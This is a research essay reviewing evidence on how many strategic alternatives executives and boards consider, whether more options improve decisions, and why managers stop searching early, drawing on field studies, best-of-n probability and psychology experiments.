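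The same summary gives the number of companies as nine, but the correct number is eleven, as in both the working paper and the version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013). The summary's figure may come from the working paper, since the government fully owned nine of the eleven companies. Nine of the eleven also supplied minutes from both committees and the full board.

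A more serious problem is that most of the decisions were not strategic. According to Schwartz-Ziv's tables, 347 of the 1,422 were formalities, including 190 approvals of minutes and 37 choices of a meeting chair. Nobody would expect a board to be given alternatives when it approves minutes. Another 223 decisions concerned contracts and purchases. Only seven were classified as strategy, although some of the 70 decisions on business projects may also have been strategic.

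Schwartz-Ziv classes 323 of the decisions as something other than supervision, including those on budgets, investments, projects, strategy, and hiring or dismissing executives. Even if all 14 or so decisions with alternatives were in that group, they would make up only about 4 percent of it. The share could be much higher for some types of decision, since all seven strategy decisions could be among those 14 or so.

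A single option here means one proposal that the board could accept or reject, so the count leaves out the status quo. The boards voted wholly or partly against the chief executive's proposal in only 2.5 percent of decisions, and in 1 percent of those on business issues.

Directors at an average company took what Schwartz-Ziv calls a major initiative in about 3.4 percent of the items, meaning they helped define what the company should do. In her example, a board discusses an issue thoroughly and then adopts a new policy of its own. Directors therefore seem to have shaped a course of action themselves more often than management gave them two options to choose from.

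Minutes don't record what happened before the meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach acknowledge that important conversations take place outside the boardroom, though they believe most of a board's work happens inside it. The 99 percent figure is good evidence about the options these boards received, but much weaker evidence about how many alternatives their companies considered.

Schwartz-Ziv coded all the minutes herself because they were confidential and in Hebrew. She reviewed the coding at least twice, but nobody else coded the minutes independently. This probably matters little for a question as simple as whether the board had two proposals before it. Still, disagreement over a few decisions could change the result noticeably in relative terms, since 28 cases instead of 14 would double the share to 2 percent.

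It is harder to know whether other boards are similar. Government ministers appointed these directors, who received a fixed fee of $185 to $350 per meeting. Their reappointment did not depend on the company's performance, so they had little financial reason to press for better proposals. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach argue that boards elsewhere probably behave similarly, because directors interviewed in other research, mostly from publicly traded American companies, described similar meetings. Those interviews support the view that boards seldom challenge the chief executive, but they do not provide a count of alternatives to compare with the 1 percent.

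### Older and newer research

*The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes* (Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret, 1976), one of the best-known studies of strategic decisions, examined 25 decision processes but does not settle how many alternatives executives consider. It is known mainly for the resulting model, which has stages similar to Simon's but separates searching for existing solutions from designing new ones.

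The model also allows for interruptions, such as a new option appearing partway through. A decision that looks like a whether-or-not choice in June may therefore have two alternatives by September. A second option also appeared later in three of Eisenhardt's four slow firms, but there it appeared because the first had failed.

Later researchers have often rated the decision process instead of counting alternatives. *An empirical foundation of strategic decision-making processes* uses 70 strategic decisions to develop measures of nine aspects of the process, including its comprehensiveness, its politics and how long it took. The number of alternatives is not one of the nine. The closest is comprehensiveness, which researchers generally define as how exhaustively an organization generates and evaluates alternatives. But a single score for both activities doesn't show whether a team studied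 four proposals briefly or one in great detail.

No new count of the alternatives in real strategic decisions seems to have appeared since 2015, so the baseline is old. The German decisions must date from the 1970s or earlier, because managers rated them about eight years later and the results were published in 1985. Hauschildt's 1982 working paper *Alternativenzahl und Effizienz von Entscheidungen* ("Number of alternatives and efficiency of decisions") suggests that the data may be older still. Eisenhardt's decisions are from the mid-1980s, and those in Nutt's largest published comparison of single and multiple options are from before 1999. The most recent evidence, the Israeli minutes, ends in 2009.

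Searching for suppliers, competitors' products or practices at other organizations has become much easier since most of these decisions were made. Executives may consider more alternatives as a result, but no count shows whether they do. Even then, the difficulty of searching was only part of the problem. Alpha's executives could have asked for a second product idea without better sources of information, and a chief executive who has already compared several proposals can list them for the board with almost no effort.

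### The counts compared

The studies differ in whose decisions they cover, at what point the researchers counted, and whether the status quo was included.

| Study | Sample | What counts as an alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutt's 1999 article | 356 decisions in North American organizations | Options that managers developed | More than one in under 20 percent |
| Gemünden and Hauschildt | 83 decisions at one German company | Options for each decision, probably with the status quo | Four options in about 5 percent; three rated far better than two |
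| Eisenhardt | 10 decisions at 8 microcomputer firms | Anything an executive mentioned, sometimes with the status quo | Two to four in every decision; more at fast firms |
| Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach | 1,422 decisions by 11 Israeli boards | Proposals that the board received, without the status quo | More than one in about 1 percent |

Researchers who counted later in the decision process tended to find fewer alternatives. Eisenhardt asked whole teams about everything they had considered and found at least two alternatives each time. Nutt looked for options that managers had developed and usually found one. The Israeli boards, at the end of the process, almost always received one. Alexander's account of informal narrowing would predict this pattern, but the evidence for each stage comes from different organizations. No study in the table followed the same decisions from the first conversation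 to the board's vote, so the number of alternatives dropped along the way is still unknown.

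## Do more alternatives make decisions better?

A second alternative probably improves a strategic decision if it differs from the first and somebody can tell which is better. Nutt and the German researchers found better results where managers had more alternatives, but these field studies alone can't establish that the extra alternatives were the cause. The managers chose how many to develop, and whatever led them to develop more may also have led to the better results. Probability theory gives a separate reason to expect a benefit and a rough idea of its size.

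### The best of several options

Suppose the machine-tool manufacturer could respond to its rival in many ways, and the values of these responses follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve in which most values lie near the mean. If its managers develop one response, they can expect it to have average value. If they develop two and pick the better one, they can expect a value 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. (The standard deviation measures how widely the values spread.) On average, the best of three lies 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four 1.03. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) tabulates these averages for up to ten options, the best of which lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

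If the average option is worth $10 million, with a standard deviation of $5 million, a firm with one option can expect $10 million. A second option raises this to $12.8 million, a third to $14.2 million and a fourth to $15.1 million. The second option adds twice as much as the third and about three times as much as the fourth. If developing each option cost $1 million, the firm should stop at three, because the fourth would add only about $0.9 million.

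These figures assume independent options, meaning that knowing the value of one would not help anyone predict the value of another. Many option lists contain variants of one idea instead. The manufacturer could buy its rival with cash, with shares, or in two stages, but if the rival is a bad business, all three will disappoint. Statisticians often write such values as a shared part plus a part that belongs to each option alone, as in *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026). If ρ is the correlation between any two options, then:

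value = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part

The shared part and the own parts each have a standard deviation of one. Because the shared part is the same in every variant, managers can gain only from differences in the own parts, and the benefit of choosing is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.8, that factor is about 0.45. On average, the best of two variants is then 0.25 standard deviations above the mean, the best of three 0.38 and the best of four 0.46. Managers gain less from choosing among four such variants than between two independent options, and would need six variants to match the two.

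### When managers misjudge the options

Managers also have to recognize the best option, and they work from forecasts that may be wrong. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) models this error using reliability, the share of the variation in judged values that reflects real differences between options. Reliability ranges from 0, where judgments are pure error, to 1, where managers see the true values.

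Errors spread the judged values more widely than the true ones, so the top-rated option looks further above average than it would under perfect judgment. On average, the share of that apparent lead that is real equals the reliability. Together, these two effects multiply the best-of-n gain by the square root of reliability, which is also the correlation between judged and true values.

Arbuzov uses an illustrative reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer of scientific work, from a meta-analysis of peer review. At that reliability, a second independent option adds 0.33 standard deviations instead of 0.56. Executives assessing an acquisition may be more or less reliable.

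| Options | Independent, judged perfectly | Correlated at 0.8, judged perfectly | Independent, reliability 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

Managers can also misjudge variants that are correlated. If two variants' values are correlated at 0.8 and managers' errors are as large as those in the last column, the second variant adds between 0.08 and 0.15 standard deviations. The lower figure applies when the errors about each variant are independent, and the higher one when the errors are as strongly correlated as the values, because an error common to both variants doesn't affect which one looks better.

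Smith and Winkler produced their table to measure disappointment, the amount by which a chosen option falls short of its estimate. In their example, three options have the same true value, but an analyst estimates each with some error. The option with the highest estimate will, on average, deliver 0.85 standard deviations less than estimated. The same figure is the real gain from choosing among three options when they differ in value and judgment is perfect. In the example with two options and a reliability of 0.34, the chosen option looks 0.97 standard deviations better than average but is only 0.33 better.

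Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that this disappointment does not depend on the options being equally good. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Because the best option's estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate must on average be right or too high.

Larger differences between options make both the choice and the forecast more accurate. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were equally spaced and whose estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst picked the best option half the time when the gap between neighboring options was 0.4, 73 percent of the time when it was 1, and 92 percent of the time when it was 2. The paper's figures for disappointment in this simulation were too low, and Smith and Winkler's correction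 (2007) raises the figure for a gap of 1 from 0.22 to 0.54.

A company that judges decisions by whether they met their forecasts may judge those with many alternatives more harshly, because the chosen alternative's forecast is more likely to have been too optimistic. To the extent that the raters in the field studies judged this way, the studies would understate the benefit of considering more alternatives.

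### Is the benefit in the field studies plausible?

The arithmetic also shows that more alternatives alone could produce a difference as large as the one in Nutt's 1999 study, where the success rate rose from 56 percent with one option to 70 percent with several. If each option has a 56 percent chance of success, two independent options will both fail 19 percent of the time, so a perfect judge could succeed in up to 81 percent of decisions. A judge with a reliability of 0.34 would succeed in about 69 percent. The close match to Nutt's result is partly luck, since the reliability comes from peer review and some of the managers had more than two options.

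In the German result, the share of decisions rated very good rose from about 11 to 68 percent, which is more than an extra option alone can explain. With the status quo left out, the comparison is probably between one real proposal and two. If each proposal has an 11 percent chance of being very good, the chance that at least one of two is very good cannot exceed 22 percent, however different they are and however well managers choose between them. Adding a third independent option to two real ones would help even less. Most of the gap must therefore come from something else, such as better proposals, easier problems, more generous ratings or chance in a small sample.

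### Other explanations for the correlation

Managers who consider more alternatives may also do other things well. An executive who asks for three proposals may also check the forecasts, consult the people affected and replace a failing project leader. The Mises Institute, an American free-market research organization, describes a study of chief executives in which firms with more structured strategy processes had higher productivity, faster growth and greater profitability. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for size, industry and country. Chief executives with MBAs or experience at well-managed firms were more likely to use such processes. Those executives probably had other good habits too, and in a simple comparison the results of those habits would appear to come from the number of alternatives.

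Nutt's comparison of single and multiple options does not control for the manager's skill. Gemünden and Hauschildt studied one company, which removes differences between companies but not between the managers inside it. Eisenhardt could not control for the fast teams' other habits either.

The difficulty of the problem could distort the comparison in either direction. If a problem is easy, the answer may be obvious, so managers develop one option and succeed. Such cases hide some of the benefit of considering alternatives. But a company in crisis may have only one feasible option, and a poor one, while a growing company in a healthy market may have several good ones. The company's situation would then produce both the longer list and the better result.

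There is some evidence that the situation affects how managers decide. For *Procedural Rationality in the Strategic Decision-Making Process* (1993), Dean and Sharfman interviewed several people about each of 57 strategic decisions in 24 companies. They measured procedural rationality, the extent to which managers collect relevant information and rely on analyzing it. Procedural rationality was related to competitive threat, how much control managers thought outsiders had over the organization, and the uncertainty of the issue. All three could also affect whether a decision succeeds. Nutt reported that his results varied little between types of organization and decision, which is somewhat reassuring, but two decisions of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty.

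People who know that a decision succeeded may also remember the process as more thorough than it was, with more options considered. Nutt largely avoided this problem by recording the steps before checking the outcome. The German count of alternatives avoids it too if the researchers made it at the time of the decisions. The later ratings are still open to bias, because managers who remembered seriously comparing proposals may have judged the result more kindly than managers who remembered approving the only one they had.

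Finally, some organizations have spare money, staff and time, which management researchers call slack. A company with slack can pay for three feasibility studies, and it can also rescue a project that runs late or over budget. Nutt's comparison does not adjust for slack. The German decisions all came from one company, so the overall finances behind them were roughly the same, although some departments may still have had more to spend than others.

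### Studies with better controls

In *Does Decision Process Matter?* (1996), Dean and Sharfman went on to test whether the process affects the result by following 52 decisions in 24 companies and asking more than one person about each. They measured success by how far a decision achieved the objectives that managers had set when they made it, and took account of how favorable the business environment was and how well the company carried out the decision. Managers who collected and analyzed information made more effective decisions, while those who pursued hidden agendas or relied on political maneuvering made less effective ones.

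This design addresses some rival explanations. Measuring the quality of implementation separates the effect of the decision process from that of execution, and controlling for the environment makes it less likely that favorable conditions produced both the analysis and the success. Slack and managers' general ability could still explain part of the relationship. The study shows that how managers in established companies make strategic decisions is related to how well those decisions turn out. It is only indirect evidence about alternatives and does not show what a second option adds, because a team can score highly on procedural rationality by analyzing a single proposal in depth.

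Walter, Kellermanns and Lechner (2012) also found that procedural rationality was important for performance in 103 high-technology alliances. Their data cover each alliance at one point in time, so managers may have described the process with its results already in mind.

The most direct evidence comes from start-ups. Gruber, MacMillan and Thompson (2008), in *Look Before You Leap*, studied how many markets the founders of technology firms had identified before entering their first one. Start-ups are useful to study because a single technology can often serve very different markets. A new sensor, for instance, might go into medical devices, cars or farm machinery. The prospects of each depend on different customers and competitors, so they are closer to independent options than three ways of paying for the same acquisition.

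Firms performed better when their founders had identified several markets before choosing one, and each additional market brought a smaller benefit, as the best-of-n calculation predicts. If these firms did better only because their founders were more careful in general, the benefit would not necessarily level off this way.

Experience is the main reason for caution. Gruber and colleagues found that serial entrepreneurs had learned from earlier start-ups to identify several markets before picking one. Those founders also had more practice at hiring, raising money and selling, which is difficult to control for fully. Founders who see more markets may also have a more versatile technology, which would be worth more even if they had looked at only one market.

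The result applies most clearly to new technology firms that have not yet entered a market. Such a firm can still go in almost any direction, and comparing markets on paper costs much less than entering the wrong one. An established manufacturer with factories, customers and contracts has fewer feasible directions, so the same amount of searching may turn up fewer good options.

### When the first idea is usually the best

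The best-of-n calculation treats each new option as a random draw from the same distribution as the first. If people think of their best idea first, later ones will be worse on average and add less. If the second option is on average one standard deviation worse than the first, an executive with perfect judgment gains an average of 0.20 standard deviations from having both, instead of 0.56.

There is good evidence that experts sometimes think of their best option first. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues reported in 1995 that the first moves skilled chess players thought of were much better than randomly selected legal moves. Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab developed the idea in *Take The First* (2003), in which handball players watched scenes from a game, named the first action that came to mind, listed others and then chose the one they thought best. The earlier options tended to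 be better, so players who kept adding options gave themselves more chances to abandon a good one.

A 2022 study applied the same procedure to 34 chess players, including grandmasters. They generated about three moves per position, and the quality fell with each successive move. Players often kept their first move as their final choice. Time pressure did not noticeably reduce the quality of the strongest players' moves, although weaker players did better without it.

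Four years later, *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with 92 somewhat weaker players and the same four positions. This time, the first move players thought of was not clearly better than later ones. Their intuitive choices were still no worse than those they made after deliberating, so thinking of more moves had no clear benefit either. Raab and colleagues conclude that taking the first option becomes reliable only at higher levels of expertise.

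Few executives are likely to have as much practice at strategic decisions as grandmasters have at chess. A strong chess player has seen thousands of similar positions and quickly learned which moves failed. A chief executive may buy three companies in a career, in different industries, and wait years to learn whether each purchase was a good idea. The research applies better to decisions that managers make often and get quick feedback on, such as how to staff a busy shift or respond to a familiar equipment fault.

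Even the chess experts generated about three options per position. Generating a worse option after the first does harm only if the player switches to it, which is more likely when the player's judgment is poor or time is short.

### Too many options

Psychologists have also studied whether more options can make people less willing to choose or less happy with their choice, an effect known as choice overload. In the experiment that started the debate, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper offered shoppers a display of either 6 or 24 jams. More people stopped at the large display, but far fewer of them bought jam.

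Later experiments often failed to find the effect. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 comparisons from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was virtually zero, but some experiments found strong overload and others found that people benefited from more choice. The researchers did not identify any condition that was sufficient to produce overload.

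Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, reached a different conclusion by grouping experiments by factors such as the complexity of the options, the difficulty of the task and how well people knew their own preferences. After accounting for these factors, they found that larger assortments did produce significant overload. The two results are compatible because harm in difficult choices and benefits in easy ones can average out to zero.

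Strategic decisions have several of the features that make choice overload more likely. The options are complex, managers may disagree about what they want, and they usually have to justify the choice to others, such as boards and shareholders. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes earlier experiments by Scheibehenne and colleagues in which most of the factors tested made no difference and only having to justify the choice increased the effect.

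Still, choice overload is a weak argument against adding a second or third alternative. Iyengar and Lepper's smaller display had six jams, which is more alternatives than executives commonly compared in any of the field studies. The experiments also mostly measured satisfaction, regret, postponement and switching, not whether people chose the better product. The research is more relevant to a manager who has an afternoon to read 30 proposals.

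### One bidder or several

Company sales are the most striking case where having several potential buyers made no visible difference. *Inside the Black Box of Private Merger Negotiations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes the puzzle that prompted this research. Since 1990, few takeovers had involved competing public bids or hostile offers, yet buyers had paid substantially more than the target's market price. One would expect lower prices without competition.

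Boone and Mulherin (2007), in *How Are Firms Sold?*, found that before the deals became public, about half of the targets in the 1990s had held private auctions among multiple bidders, while the rest had negotiated with one. The targets' shareholders gained about as much in auctions as in negotiations, measured by the movement of the share price around the news of the deal.

A second bidder may still be valuable. Sellers chose their method, and a seller may have negotiated with one buyer because that buyer could clearly pay the most. An auction also requires the seller to show confidential information to several companies, some of which may be competitors. A seller who negotiates with one bidder can usually threaten to invite others, so the bidder may have to offer a competitive price even if no rival appears.

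The best-of-n figures also need adjusting for auctions. When bidders raise their offers until only one remains, the seller receives roughly what the second-highest bidder was willing to pay. If bidders' valuations are independent and normally distributed, that amount averages 0.56 standard deviations below the mean valuation with two bidders, the mean itself with three, and 0.30 standard deviations above it with four. More bidders should raise the price, but a skilled negotiator who knows what a single buyer can afford might do just as well.

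Boone and Mulherin's finding applies to the price shareholders receive once a company is seriously considering a sale. Like the hospital with five bids for the same scanner, a company with five bidders may have considered only one course of action. To find out whether to sell at all, its directors would have needed to compare the sale with staying independent or selling a single division.

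## Why do executives stop at one or two, and do they notice what is missing?

Executives often consider only one or two alternatives because they stop searching once they find an acceptable one, and because organizations tend to produce single proposals that somebody backs. Stopping early can be sensible when searching takes a lot of time or money and the option at hand is good. But executives have to guess what further searching would find, and in experiments people usually underestimate how much they have left out.

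### The first acceptable option ends the search

Herbert Simon gave the best-known explanation in a 1955 article on how people choose when they cannot work out every option and consequence. Simon's decision maker sets a minimum standard, examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets it, which Simon later called satisficing. In 1958, James March and Simon applied the idea to organizations, comparing it to searching a haystack for a needle sharp enough to sew with rather than the sharpest one.

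The number of options a satisficer examines depends on what share of possible options would pass. Suppose the machine-tool manufacturer wants a response to its rival that will pay for itself within five years. If half of all possible responses meet that standard, its managers will stop after one option half the time and after two a quarter of the time. If 71 percent meet it, they will stop after one in 71 percent of decisions, the same share that stopped at one in Nutt's study of 168 decisions. Managers who aren't lazy can therefore stop this early if their standards are easy to meet.

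In Simon's account, a manager's standard for accepting an option also rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. A manager whose first two ideas fail may therefore accept a third that they would have rejected at the start. Three of the four computer firms that decided slowly in Eisenhardt's study also considered their options one at a time.

### Searching close to the problem

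Richard Cyert and James March argued in 1963 that organizations search for solutions when a problem forces them to, and that they start close to the symptom and to what they already do. If sales fall, managers look first at the sales department. They consider new prices or a revised product before leaving the market, and widen the search only if the nearby solutions fail. People's training also affects where they look. An engineer may blame the design of a machine that a sales manager thinks is too expensive.

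Students seem to search in a similar way. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) describes six years of experiments at the University of Oklahoma, including several in which students suggested solutions to the campus parking shortage. In the first parking experiment, nearly two-thirds proposed a multistory parking structure, an idea the student newspaper was publicizing at the time. Only 7 percent proposed improving the trolley and the local transit system, which raters considered the best idea.

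Managers understand options close to existing practice better and can judge them more accurately. But these options also tend to resemble one another, so managers gain less from comparing them.

### Solutions that arrive before the problem

Sometimes nobody searches for alternatives because the solution came before the problem. Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen described this in 1972 in their garbage can model. Problems, solutions, people and occasions for deciding arrive more or less independently, and a decision connects whichever happen to be present at the same time. A solution might be a product a vendor wants to sell or a skill a department wants to use.

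Cohen and colleagues had universities in mind, where goals are often unclear and people move in and out of decisions. They explored the model in a computer simulation, which can show what follows from its assumptions but not how often real organizations behave that way. Nutt found that 37 percent of decisions started with a ready-made idea, which suggests that this behavior is common.

Suppose an investment bank tells the machine-tool manufacturer's chief executive that a rival is for sale. The chief executive looks for a problem that the purchase would solve and settles on the loss of customers. The managers then ask whether buying the rival would bring customers back, and perhaps it would. But they don't ask what else would bring customers back, because the discussion began with the purchase. The sale also has a deadline, which gives them a reason not to search more widely.

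### Sponsors and their subordinates

A proposal usually has a sponsor, who has spent time on it and told other people that it will work. Sponsors may stop looking for alternatives partly because of escalation of commitment, and partly because making a case for something can change how a person sees the whole problem.

In one of the Oklahoma experiments, students read about a young man who had taken over a small-town Ford dealership after his father's death. The experimenters asked each student to write a convincing story in which the business succeeded or failed because of either the man's personality or the economy. The students then wrote at least five other stories about what might happen. Whatever their first story, they predicted success and failure about equally often, but they kept returning to the same causes. Those who had first written about personality tended to ignore the economy.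 In a second experiment, students remembered the facts of the case well, so Gettys attributes the effect to how they had interpreted them.

An executive who has written the case for an acquisition may have the same difficulty. When the board asks for alternatives, the executive may suggest other companies to buy, because they attributed the firm's troubles to its size in the original case.

Another person's suggestion can also influence which possibilities people consider. In another experiment, participants guessed what an unknown place might be from three clues: most people spend only a short time there, it has unusual smells, and it opens only during business hours. Participants given "bakery" as a first guess were more likely to add restaurants and flower shops, while those given "dump" were more likely to add chemical plants and sewage works. A first guess of the kind most people would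 have made anyway had little effect, but an unusual one led people to consider more types of place. An unexpected first proposal could therefore broaden a discussion, although the first proposals executives receive are often obvious.

Subordinates may see options the sponsor has missed, but when the sponsor is their boss, they have reasons to keep quiet. Criticizing the proposal may annoy the boss, and offering a competing one means asking the boss to put aside months of work. The University of Wisconsin committee dropped ideas because of mere rumors about what the governor's office would dislike. Alpha's executives did oppose their chief executive's product, but only after almost a year of work on it.

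### One finished recommendation

Some organizations teach their staff to present a single option. A memorandum on "completed staff work" that circulated in the US Army during the Second World War told staff officers to study a problem and keep revising their work until they had one proposed action, the best of those they had considered. The chief would only have to approve or reject it. The doctrine later spread to companies and government offices.

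The doctrine is useful because a chief executive cannot repeat every department's analysis, and people who must put their names to one recommendation have a good reason to get it right. It allows a wide search, but it leaves the comparison to the staff and gives the chief one recommendation to accept or reject. From the finished paper, the chief often can't tell whether the staff compared five options or considered only one. The Israeli boards that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied may have had the same difficulty.

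When an executive asks for more options, the staff immediately need more time, while the benefit is uncertain and may take years to appear. Asking for three proposals can also look indecisive, especially when the decision is already late. Managers told Nutt that they felt short of time, but fear of looking indecisive is harder to document because few executives would admit to it.

### When stopping at one is sensible

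A manager who stops at one option may simply have found a good one. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the manufacturer's options are worth $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $5 million, and that developing each one costs $1 million. This time the managers develop one option, learn its value, and then decide whether to develop another. If the first turns out to be worth $10 million, a second would improve on it by an average of $2.0 million, counting a worse option as no improvement. If the first is worth $15 million, the average improvement is only $0.4 million, which is less than the cost of looking. For normally distributed values:

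expected improvement = σ × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))]

Here σ is the standard deviation, and z is how many standard deviations the first option is above the mean. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the chance that a new option beats the first.

The firm should stop searching once the expected improvement from another option is less than the cost of searching for one. In this example, that happens when it has an option worth about $12.5 million. From the outside, a firm that follows this rule looks like a satisficer because it accepts the first option above a fixed standard, but it has worked out that standard from the costs and benefits of searching.

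About 31 percent of first options would be worth more than $12.5 million, so even a firm that calculated perfectly would stop after one option in nearly a third of its decisions. Stopping after one option in 71 percent of decisions would be justified only if each further option cost about $3.7 million, more than a third of what an average option is worth. Managers who cannot compare options accurately gain less from having more of them, so a lower cost would justify stopping early. With the reliability of 0.34 from the earlier calculation, that cost falls to about $2.1 million per option.

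Searching for another option is sometimes not worth it, particularly if the delay would let a competitor buy the company first. But managers can often learn a lot about a second option before developing it fully, so the case for stopping at one is weaker when a rough comparison would take little time or money.

The calculation assumes that managers know the average value and spread of the options they have not developed. In practice they have to guess, and if they underestimate what is left to find, they will stop too early however carefully they weigh the costs.

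### Missing causes

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012) reprints a 1978 experiment on whether people notice omissions. The experiment used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into categories. The tree showed why a car might fail to start.

In the experiment described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), one group of college students saw a tree with six main causes of a car failing to start and a seventh category, "all other problems". A second group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief, and a third saw it without the branches for the battery, fuel and other engine problems. All the students were told that the main categories probably did not cover every possibility. They then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category.

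Students who saw the full tree attributed about 8 in 100 failures to "all other problems" and another 39 to the starting system, ignition and mischief. Students whose tree left out those three branches should therefore have attributed about 47 to "all other problems". They attributed only about 15 to that category and the other 32 or so to the causes they could see.

A second study found the same effect. The researchers also repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience and were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues report in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* that physicians also discounted possibilities that a case description did not list. Knowledge may still help somewhat, since people in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* who knew more about the subject made better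 allowance for missing branches, though not enough.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested forgetting against two other possible explanations, ambiguity and credibility. People might think of a missing cause but place it under a visible branch because the categories are ambiguous. Or they might find the tree credible and assume that whoever drew it had included the main causes.

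A board might reasonably assume this if its planning department usually finds the best options. But that record would not help the directors notice when the department had missed one.

The fault-tree experiments concern causes rather than options, and boards rarely estimate the chance that their list is missing the best option. These results suggest that if boards did, they would underestimate it.

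### Missing actions

The parking experiments are closer to drafting an option list. Students imagined they were representatives on the university's parking committee and listed every solution they could think of, with no time limit. In a second problem, they looked for housing for a Canadian friend who had no money or credit and could not legally work in the United States.

The experimenters pooled everyone's ideas and sorted them into broad strategies and specific versions of each. Other people then rated the actions' value. For the parking problem, a typical student listed about 11 actions, two or three of which scored above 45 on a scale where the best action scored 100. The pooled list contained 25 such actions. Gettys, Pliske and colleagues later published research from this program in a journal article, *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (1987).

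The students also thought their lists were nearly complete. When the experimenters asked how many good actions they had missed, the median answers in three groups were between 2.5 and 3. Gettys suggests that the same failure of memory causes both errors, because people who cannot recall an action also cannot count it among the ones they have missed.

Offering students money made little difference in a follow-up experiment. Those who could earn up to a dollar for each action, depending on its quality, did about as well as those who received no such payment. Those who earned 50 cents for every action did slightly better.

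The students apparently knew enough to produce more solutions but had defined the problem too narrowly to think of them. When some of them said they had run out of ideas, the experimenters gave them general hints, such as finding more parking without building any. These students added an average of 3.4 actions within minutes, from 1.7 new strategies. Others received specific examples, such as painting the lines closer together, and added only 1.3 actions from 0.5 new strategies.

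The comparison with 25 good actions makes the students look worse than they were, because the 25 include different versions of the same strategy, which don't count as separate alternatives under the definition used here. In the experiment with hints, students had found three or four of the six broad strategies before they received any help. Any one person's list also looks incomplete next to a pooled list, and more so as more people contribute to the pool. Still, a list that covers most of the strategies can leave out the best version of each.

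### Missing objectives

People also forget some of their objectives when they make a decision. This can shorten the list of options, because each objective can suggest more of them. If executives at the machine-tool manufacturer think only about winning back customers, they may consider a price cut or an acquisition. They may also consider a new product if they remember that they want the company to depend less on one industry.

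In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in an important personal decision. The students then read a master list of about 30 possible objectives, checked those relevant to them, and marked which of these they had already listed.

| Students | Decision | Relevant objectives | Already listed | Recognized only on the master list |
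|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 full-time MBA students | Choosing an MBA program | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 70 executive MBA students | Choosing an MBA program | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| 28 first-year MBA students | Choosing a summer internship | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Many of the missing objectives were important. In the first study, 71 percent of students had missed at least one of their own top five. In the second, students ranked their objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Of these students, 79 percent had missed one of their top five, and 35 percent had missed the most important one.

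The students in the third study were choosing an internship at the time. They had a week to think about their objectives, received a reminder halfway through, and could consult other people. They still missed more than half of their objectives, and rated the missing ones 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

A master list might persuade people that they want things they had never cared about. When the researchers asked for the ratings, they included an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees. It scored only 2.9, so students did not rate everything as important. But it was not on the master list, so the low score does not show how carefully they checked the boxes there. Lack of effort is a less convincing explanation, because in the first study the students who listed the fewest objectives did not recognize more of them afterwards.

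Ralph Keeney had seen executives leave out objectives too. In 1995, he began helping the disk-drive maker Seagate Technology set objectives for a software business it had assembled from about a dozen acquired firms. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked about groups such as customers and shareholders, and let them revise their lists afterwards. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but on average each named only 14, or 36 percent. Half named no objective in the category for contributing value to customers.

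The executives later agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted to achieve. But they agreed as a group, and an executive may be reluctant to tell a colleague that an objective is irrelevant. Each executive also ran or knew a different part of the business, so some specialization is unsurprising. Bond and colleagues did not test whether forgetting objectives leads to worse decisions.

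### How well students stand in for executives

Apart from the Seagate interviews, the evidence on omissions comes mostly from students, with some from mechanics, physicians and other specialists. The weekend executive MBA students are probably the closest to managers, and they missed about as many objectives as the full-time students.

People differ widely in how many options they think of. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) asked 12 graduate psychology students how their department could continue to attract talented students. The students suggested an average of 26 different actions each, about twice as many as undergraduates had suggested in an earlier experiment on another problem. The graduate students knew their department well and had more than one session, and either might explain the difference.

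The researchers therefore compared the same graduate students with undergraduates on the problem of the penniless friend, about which the graduate students had no special knowledge. The graduate students found an average of 5.0 of the six broad strategies, and the undergraduates found 3.2. Only four undergraduates did better than the weakest graduate student.

The graduate students also scored about twice as high on a test of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. The test asks for unusual uses of household objects, such as a coat hanger. Engelmann and Gettys think this ability probably explains the graduate students' success, but they don't settle what effect expertise had. Executives may be better at divergent thinking than undergraduates, but companies can also promote people for carrying out one plan well, which is a different skill.

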